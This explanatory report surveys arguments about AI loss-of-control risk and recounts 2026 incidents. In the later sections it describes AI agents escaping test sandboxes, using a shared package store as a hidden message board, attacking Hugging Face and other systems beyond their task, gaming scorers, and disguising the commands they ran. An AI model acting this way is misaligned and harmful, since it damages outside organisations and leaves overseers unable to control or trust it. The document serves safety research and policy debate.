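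Suppose an agent that maintains a company's network deletes customer records by mistake. The staff notice and restore a backup. Now suppose a different agent has a goal that requires those records to stay deleted. If it plans well, it corrupts the backups first, waits until the last good copy has expired, and then deletes the originals. The second agent may be only somewhat better at planning, but the staff can no longer restore the records. People who see far more capable systems as the main danger therefore expect a different kind of danger, even if capability improves gradually.

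A good planner could surely foresee that people might correct it. The argument also depends on two far less certain steps, that training will produce systems with lasting goals of their own and that those goals will conflict with people's. Overseers may also have AI tools that are nearly as capable as the system they are checking.

### Three versions of the argument

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues focus on agents that plan over long periods. Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to take the actions that earn the most reward, a score for how well it has done. A sufficiently capable agent might find that seizing control of the reward was a more reliable way to get a high score than doing its job. People could interrupt this, so the agent would have an incentive to deceive them and remove their control. Cohen and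 colleagues think long-term planning agents in general would have the same incentive.

They also think tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. If a test gives the agent a real chance to escape control, the test itself is dangerous. If it doesn't, a capable agent may recognise this and behave well. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources needed to build them. Kolt and Hadfield, two of the co-authors, also work on liability and legal infrastructure for today's agents, so concern about later systems evidently doesn't prevent work on present ones.

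Bengio, another co-author, later proposed an alternative with other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Developers could build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals to pursue in it. To keep it from becoming an agent, they would, among other measures, fix its training objective independently of the AI's effects on the world. People could use it for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. The paper considers using agents for that research particularly dangerous.

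Somebody could still turn a Scientist AI into an agent by connecting it to tools and repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, and companies would have a commercial reason to do so. The proposal might therefore remove the danger from a system with its own aims but not the danger from people who use it as an agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go furthest, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that developers don't write a model's aims into it; training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody fully understands the result. They conclude that a superintelligent system, one much more capable than any human, would almost certainly pursue aims other than human welfare if developers built it with anything like present methods. In doing so, it would use up what people need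 to survive. Engineers usually learn from failed attempts, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it. They want an international ban on building such systems.

The wider case does not depend on their near-certainty. Someone could think that training will probably produce a harmless system and still consider far more capable systems the main danger, because a permanent loss would be so large.

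### How a small chance can outweigh many accidents

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents cause 1,000 accidents a year, each costing $50 million, and that people recover from all of them. The accidents would cost $50 billion a year, or $1 trillion over 20 years. Suppose also that a permanent loss of control would be as bad as losing $1,000 trillion. If the chance of that happening over the same 20 years is above 0.1%, the expected loss from it is larger than the loss from the accidents.

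| Invented chance of permanent loss over 20 years | Expected loss | Compared with the accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 trillion | Ten times as large |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | Equal |
| 0.01% | $0.1 trillion | One tenth as large |

The ranking changes at a probability of 0.1%. Records of past disasters cannot show whether the true probability is above or below that, so two careful people could reach opposite conclusions from the same accident figures.

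The ranking also depends on the dollar value assigned to the permanent loss. If the estimate counts the lives of all the future generations that human extinction would prevent, $1,000 trillion may be far too low. But with a high enough value, even a one-in-a-billion chance of such a loss would outweigh every accident, and the same reasoning would apply to any other imaginable catastrophe. The argument is more convincing when its supporters can give a reason to think the probability isn't tiny.

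The risk with the larger expected loss isn't automatically the best place to spend the next dollar either. Suppose a programme of safety research would lower the 1% chance in the table by one hundredth, to 0.99%. That would save $100 billion in expected losses, while a programme with the same budget that prevented a fifth of the accidents would save $200 billion. Preventing accidents would then be the better use of the money, even though their total cost is only a tenth of the other expected loss.

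Irreversibility also matters because people can improve on a poor response only if the harm is recoverable. The owner of a deleted database can restore it, seek compensation and limit the next agent's permissions. None of this is possible after a permanent loss of control, so any protection has to be in place beforehand. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) name an irreversible loss of human control as one of the risks of more autonomous AI, alongside large-scale social harms and malicious use.

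### How AI could shorten the time available

People may have time to study the danger first if it is decades away, but they would have much less if AI took over the work of improving AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 working paper of the same name, whose authors include Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress happening in months or less.

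Only thousands of people currently do research on the most advanced AI. But a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, so AI that matched expert researchers could add the equivalent of millions more. These systems would help build successors that were even better at research. Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its research and development in August with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier, although the company used its own models to rate the work.

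Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports the paper's estimate that, if nothing slowed the process, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, so a year's advances would take about five weeks. UK regulators published their statements on Muse 55 to 84 days after its US release. At ten times today's speed, AI would advance as much in that time as it now does in about 1.5 to 2.3 years.

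People would also know less about what was happening, because AI would be doing the research they now do themselves. A company slightly ahead of its rivals could gain a decisive lead, and GovAI warns that even the prospect of this could lead to international conflict. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports the view that the most extreme result of losing control could be human extinction.

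The authors acknowledge that limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs could each prevent this acceleration, according to *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026). A large training run takes three months or more, so a year's progress in five weeks would require either much faster training or improvements that don't need a new large run, such as better software around an existing model.

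### Whether the feedback is strong enough

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep accelerating without growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers reach the same capability with less computing. By one measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

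In the basic version of the model, acceleration sustains itself if:

$$a + (b \times c) > 1$$

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% increase in another:

- *a* is the direct effect of more efficient algorithms on the rate of further improvement. Historically it has been below 1 in many industries, because researchers find the easier ideas first.
- *b* is the effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement.
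- *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

With illustrative values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*, the total is 0.8. AI is helping with research, but each 1% gain in efficiency speeds up further improvement by only 0.8%, so the growth rate gradually falls. If better AI raised *b* to 1, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

Using real data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model capability, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% per point. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain would multiply research productivity by about 2.4, and a 15% gain by about 4.

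This is evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has not yet begun. Progress could still be rapid, because companies can keep adding computing power and staff, which the condition deliberately leaves out. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the researchers say the return has been rising. That rise could stop if AI remained poor at choosing research questions, or if companies lacked the computing power to test all of AI's ideas.

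Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a different reason for caution. He shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for one round of the feedback loop, from one generation of AI to the next, rapidly approaches zero. That is hard to reconcile with three-month training runs. Suppose every generation doubles capability. If each takes three months, capability grows 16-fold in a year, which is fast but still ordinary exponential growth. If the first takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an infinite number of generations would fit into six months.

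But growth in capability doesn't have to become infinite to be dangerous. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. If generations took three months each and multiplied capability by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16, capability would be 1,024 times greater after a year, and overseers would be in serious trouble long before any mathematical limit mattered.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get more dramatic results in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models how a richer economy pays for more research. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. But the simulation assumes from the start that AI can do all software research, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have reached that point. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* reports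 that the company has no system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the acceleration is real enough to act on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. His other reason for acting is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

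In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much from current models, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He disagrees with Cohen and colleagues, who doubt that tests would reveal the dangerous tendencies of a sufficiently capable agent.

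In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that companies would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. In Ord's terms, the rule would stop the time between generations from approaching zero. But companies might avoid it by making many improvements, each too small to make a model count as "much more capable".

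Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Critics disagree about whether such measures are trustworthy or sufficient. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to go public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei partly answers this objection in his November essay by asking for binding rules, although a company can still benefit from the rules it proposes.

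Others want more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the more basic assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk very small. If he is right, an extra year would help much less than Amodei expects.

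### Forecasts of AGI and automated research

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | When made | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 |
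| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests, including an exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A "general" AI passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 60% chance by the end of 2028 |

The expert panel's median forecast of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel's median member considers 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the answers imply very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption. The institute says recent results on AI tests suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

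The event Clark forecasts could happen before AGI. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he calls his view reluctant because the consequences would be so large. An AI might learn to improve AI while remaining worse than people at law or accounting. Cunningham and colleagues also consider this possibility when they distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. A person could therefore accept Clark's forecast and still expect AGI in 2050.

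The September paper tentatively dates the automation of months-long research projects to mid-2028. A rough extrapolation gives a similar date. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the forecasting group AI Futures estimate in their April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a time horizon of nearly five hours, and a three-month project takes about 520 working hours. Closing that gap would take between six and seven doublings, which puts the date between about February and May 2028. If each doubling took seven months instead, the date would be late 2029. Both results assume that the trend continues, and both count a project as automated even if AI fails at it half the time. Real research may also be harder to automate than METR's tasks.

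### Is the argument too speculative?

Nobody has seen an AI permanently escape human control, and the September paper describes its evidence on an intelligence explosion as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, according to Diario TI. A workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that some experts expect automated research to lead to rapid acceleration, while others see AI as a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already use.

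A lack of direct evidence makes the probability uncertain but doesn't make it small. In the invented example, a person who couldn't choose between 0.01% and 1% would have no good reason to ignore the risk. They would have reason to fund research that might narrow the range, and to take precautions that would be only a small burden if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for stronger justification is still reasonable for measures that impose a heavy burden, such as a ban. The more a proposal burdens people who have harmed no one, the less it can depend on a probability that its supporters can't estimate.

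### Could any test count against it?

People who fear that agents have concealed aims can cite bad behavior in a test as evidence and explain good behavior by saying that the agent was hiding its aims. Because their theory fits either result, it doesn't predict which one a test will produce.

The strength of this objection depends on how often a model with a hidden aim would pass the test. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model has a 10% chance of hiding a dangerous aim, and that a harmless model passes 95% of the time. If a model with a hidden aim passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden aim only to about 9.5%. If it passes just 20% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 2.3%. So a pass is informative only if concealment is difficult, which researchers can study separately. They can, for example, train a model to hide an aim and measure how often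 other researchers find it, or check whether models behave differently when they seem to know they are being tested.

Such experiments are safest on models too weak to do much damage. Cohen and colleagues' claim is harder to test directly because it concerns agents more capable than any that exist, and a method that works on today's models might fail on those. But evidence could still count against the claim. If models became steadily better at planning without becoming any better at deceiving their testers, the case for banning capable planning agents would be weaker.

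### Does it need a sharp threshold?

AI progress has usually been gradual, though the argument can sound as if AI will be safe until a particular day and uncontrollable afterwards. Gradual progress should produce warnings. A system that is bad at concealment would presumably appear before one that is good at it, and its developers would catch it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which self-sustaining acceleration starts when the feedback from AI becomes stronger than the growing difficulty of research. This needn't happen at any particular level of capability, and it can happen before anyone sees progress speed up. Growing difficulty can later end the acceleration. If companies share their improvements, the whole industry can pass this point even though no single company has. An evaluator inside one company could therefore correctly report that the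 company's own feedback was too weak for acceleration, and still miss that the industry had passed the point.

Warnings also help only if people fix the underlying problem. If a developer trains a model to stop every deception that its tests detect, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to deceive in ways the tests miss, and the test results would look the same in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the first system in a position to take control successfully will face a situation its developers have never tested, because no earlier system will have been in that position. Gradual progress weakens this argument without removing it, because earlier systems would at least show developers what kinds of deception to look for.

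## What the incidents of 2026 show about later risk

If AI progress is gradual, weaker systems should give some warning of what stronger ones might do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, an incident OpenAI describes as a "warning shot". Anthropic's agents also got into computers they had no permission to use. In most of these cases a developer was training or testing the agents, often with safeguards switched off, so the breaches are weak evidence of how often customers' agents do such things. They are better evidence of what capable agents do when a task turns out to be impossible or its limits are badly set.

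### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access and meant to keep most of them from communicating with one another. It left some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible.

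OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to training runs two months earlier, in May. Some of those runs helped produce a research model that the company never planned to release. On 12 May, an agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many agents shared, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them.

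An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed it. It then revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

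A day later the agents had a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what happened next from records OpenAI let them examine. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check that they had also used the intended flaw, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

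Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed online. Early the next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated files. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing to help, and about 700 took part in all. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack faded when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and had gained administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, when an alert led the company to investigate.

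The attack gained the agents nothing, because they could have submitted the flags they already had. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag.

Hugging Face was the main target, but Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while working out what it could do.

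The independent investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they relied on AI to read most of them, and they warn that the AI was often unreliable. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it let them use about $400,000 worth of its models' output for free. They had agreed not to assess how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Their report therefore independently supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its account of why they did it.

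### Breaches by other agents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

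In each test, Claude had to find a flag on another machine. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had left the connection open, so Claude didn't need to escape from anything. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
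|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real but continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Considered that it might be on the real internet but decided it was in a simulation |
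| An unreleased research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then treated the systems' 2026 date as evidence that the environment was staged. People use a model after its training data ends, so the true date can look wrong to it.

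Only the newest model stopped, and Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But each model had a different task, and the newest one appears only once in the table. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

OpenAI has also found more cases, and by 26 September it had notified over 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity", TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports. In some of these cases, the models had only used internet access in ways OpenAI didn't intend, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The attack on Hugging Face was the most severe case OpenAI had found so far, but the company had about 50 petabytes of data to search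 and expected the review to take months. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Like other incident counts, these numbers depend partly on how hard each company looks for incidents.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Tests with a known number of runs avoid that problem. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs with safeguards off. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, this result is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 14%.

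The institute also compared two OpenAI models in a full simulation. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Supply-chain attacks reach a target through software it relies on, much as Mythos 5's package reached the security company. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests were switched off.

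Astra, the newer model, was therefore 4.6 times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to complete such an attack. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's hopeful pattern, because completing an attack requires both a willingness to try and the skill to succeed. If both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, for example, success rates of about 73% for Astra and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol would produce the institute's results with no difference in willingness. To find out whether Astra is also more willing, one would need to know how often each model tried.

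The completed attacks matter to potential victims whatever the explanation. A model that is better at hacking than an earlier one can do more damage even if it is no more willing to exceed its task.

### Bad containment or bad aims?

On one reading, these were failures of configuration and containment. OpenAI gave agents tasks they couldn't solve and ran them next to a shared service with security flaws, while its monitors were off. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Staff also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

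OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. The company tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before acting), would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

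Even if the extra instructions made incidents a hundred times rarer, some would still occur. Suppose, as an invented example, that one run in ten led to an attack on infrastructure without the instructions. With them, the rate would be one in a thousand, and tens of thousands of agents would still produce tens of attacks.

Bad containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they continued after writing that they shouldn't. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Opus 4.7 likewise carried on after recognising that it was inside a real company's systems. Having a way out didn't determine what an agent would do, since some agents that found OpenAI's message board refused to take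 part.

On the other reading, the incidents are early evidence of misalignment, because training had taught the models to pursue a high score in ways their developers never intended. OpenAI's review found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, the models increasingly probed for hidden files and for weaknesses in the systems around them. Some of these methods earned rewards, which made the model more likely to use them again. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a security flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the software into its answer and received a high reward.

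Misalignment explains the agents' persistence and their efforts to fool the scorer, but it doesn't easily explain why ordinary instructions had such a large effect. It also fits some of Anthropic's cases poorly. Mythos 5 was wrong about where it was, and an agent with acceptable aims can do harm if it mistakes a real company for part of an exercise. Anthropic found no run in which Claude pursued a goal of its own. But Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went to unacceptable lengths whatever it believed about where it was, including trying to get money for a phone number to open an email account.

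According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Either a perfect sandbox or well-behaved agents would have prevented it. The practical disagreement is about which safeguards will still work when models are more capable. If containment was the main problem, developers need defences that improve as fast as their models' hacking skills. If the models' aims were the main problem, developers also need training that holds up in situations they didn't foresee.

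Future tests could help to separate the two.

| Test | Result that would favour the containment reading | Result that would favour the misalignment reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get an impossible task, clear limits and a way to give up, while a route to the internet stays open | They report that the task is impossible and leave the route alone | Many still take the route |
| Successive models take the same simulated test, with the limits stated and attempts counted as well as successes | Attempts stay rare as skill improves | Attempts become more common as skill improves |
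| Agents learn that a monitor reads their reasoning | Their reasoning still matches what they do | They keep breaking rules but stop writing about it |

Simulations are the safest place for such tests, but Mythos 5 shows a difficulty with them. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would refuse to do in reality, or the reverse. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Investigators would mainly ask what "motives" led to the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The first investigation of the Hugging Face attack had to leave these questions out.

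### Exceeding the task

Exceeding the limits of a task is the behaviour with the strongest evidence among those that might carry over to more capable systems. Models from two developers did it in real systems, and the UK AI Security Institute observed it in its tests. Customers' agents do it too. For example, the agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had meant it to use.

OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. The rate could also rise with task difficulty. This matters for later systems because people want agents to work for longer on harder problems. An agent that gives up after ten minutes rarely starts looking for flaws in the software around it. OpenAI says persistence is valuable, so it is unlikely to train models out of it. Instead, the company is starting to reward models for stopping safely or asking for help when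 a task is broken.

### Gaming the test

Models will probably keep gaming tests as long as developers train them with automatic scores that don't fully capture what people want. OpenAI calls this reward hacking and says it has existed for at least a decade. In an early example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The agents in July 2026 went further, attacking another company to learn about a scorer.

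The agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious trials of this, but they can't rule out that they missed better disguised ones.

Safety tests also have scorers, so if a model will tamper with records to pass a hacking test, a good result on an honesty test is weaker evidence that the model is honest.

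This comparison has an important limit, because the agents tried to fool an automatic scorer and seldom tried to fool people. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, describes a representative example of the most severe cases of deceiving people that the researchers found, in which an agent proposed a harmful software change under a misleading description. The agents also discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, which they seemed to assume the scorer wouldn't read.

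OpenAI's monitors are useful because of that openness, which may not last. The company tries to avoid training on chains of thought because doing so could teach a model to hide its plans. A more capable model might also be able to plan an attack without writing much down. Whether later systems remain this open probably matters more to the fear of concealed aims than whether they continue to cheat.

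### Coordination among agents

The clearest surprise was how well the agents worked together. They divided up the work, developed commands such as HOLD and VETO, and shared tools. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' scores but give the group information. Some of these experiments required more than one agent.

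Agents also weakened each other's restraint. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test target. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined the attack.

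The coordination was far from perfect. Agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. They built modified versions of the programs they were supposed to break into, but the investigators never saw the system use one. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

Agents also restrained one another. One suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and invited the others to object, and another told it not to. At times, agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues counted which agents joined the attack but didn't test what would have happened if more agents had refused early, so it isn't clear whether a few well-behaved agents could have stopped the group.

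#### General capability from many agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, argues that this kind of coordination could change how AGI arrives. Most safety research focuses on a single system with general abilities. The paper suggests that general capability might first appear as "patchwork AGI", a group of agents whose skills and tools complement each other, though no agent is generally capable alone. For example, one agent might find legal documents, a second extract the figures, a third write software to analyse them and a fourth assign the work. Together they could do jobs that none of them could do alone, without anyone having decided to build such a system.

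If that is right, a developer could test every model thoroughly and still miss a dangerous system that exists only when the agents are connected. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to govern the connections as well as the agents. They propose controlled markets where agents trade services, with limits on what passes between the market and the outside world. The markets would keep records so that people could audit transactions, and agents would have reputations that they could lose.

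The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this argument. The agents achieved things as a group that a single agent probably couldn't have, and testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this ability. But the attack doesn't test the central claim about complementary skills, because one research model did most of the work and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. Many copies of one model can try more ideas at once and share what they find, but they have the same blind spots. The group was also good at one thing, hacking, which is much narrower than general capability.

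The proposed remedy, a controlled market, works only if agents can't trade outside it. In the incident, OpenAI's agents wrote messages in folder names in a package store, which nobody had thought of as a way to communicate. The designers of a market would have to anticipate such channels or notice them quickly.

### What nobody has shown

No incident in 2026 revealed an agent with a lasting, concealed aim of its own. In the main published cases, the agents' reasoning was aimed at completing a task people had given them or scoring well on it. Some of OpenAI's agents came closer to what people fear when they stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group, but the group's purpose was still to pass ExploitGym.

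The behaviour survived one attempt to remove it. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped the message board, but agents had built another by 8 July. They didn't need to remember the first one. The research model had been in training while the earlier board and internet access were available, and OpenAI thinks this training made the model more likely to come up with the idea. Wiping the board didn't undo that training. Unlike a hidden aim, though, a learned habit is something developers can see in the transcripts and try to train away.

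No one has shown that agents can resist people determined to stop them. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI ended the runs and quarantined the research model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The agents repeatedly got past particular controls, and their administrator access to an OpenAI cluster might have given them some power to interfere, but there is no evidence that they tried to keep themselves running.

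This is less reassuring than it may seem. Nobody set out to test whether the agents would resist a shutdown, and the investigators had agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, but that took 69 days, from 12 May, when an agent left its request for the missing file, to 20 July. A system that was trying to hide might have taken much longer to find. People who fear loss of control expect noticing the problem to be the hard part, and the incident gives some support to that view.

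### Pauses and a withheld release

Both developers stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. OpenAI paused work with its most advanced models on research systems where the models could run code. It also suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

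A second pause followed within a month. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause began on about 20 September. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, which left the public unable to judge for three weeks whether the conditions for resuming were adequate.

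OpenAI used the pause mainly to improve containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training and testing, and attempts by the company's strongest models to break out of them. The models escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across barriers, using flaws that OpenAI says it then fixed. OpenAI reports finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording does not rule out a route that takes more effort, like the one the agents found in July.

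In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the model fits the misalignment reading better than the pauses do. A better sandbox can protect outsiders while a model is in training, but customers want an agent that can reach their email and databases, so they depend much more on the agent itself staying within its scope.

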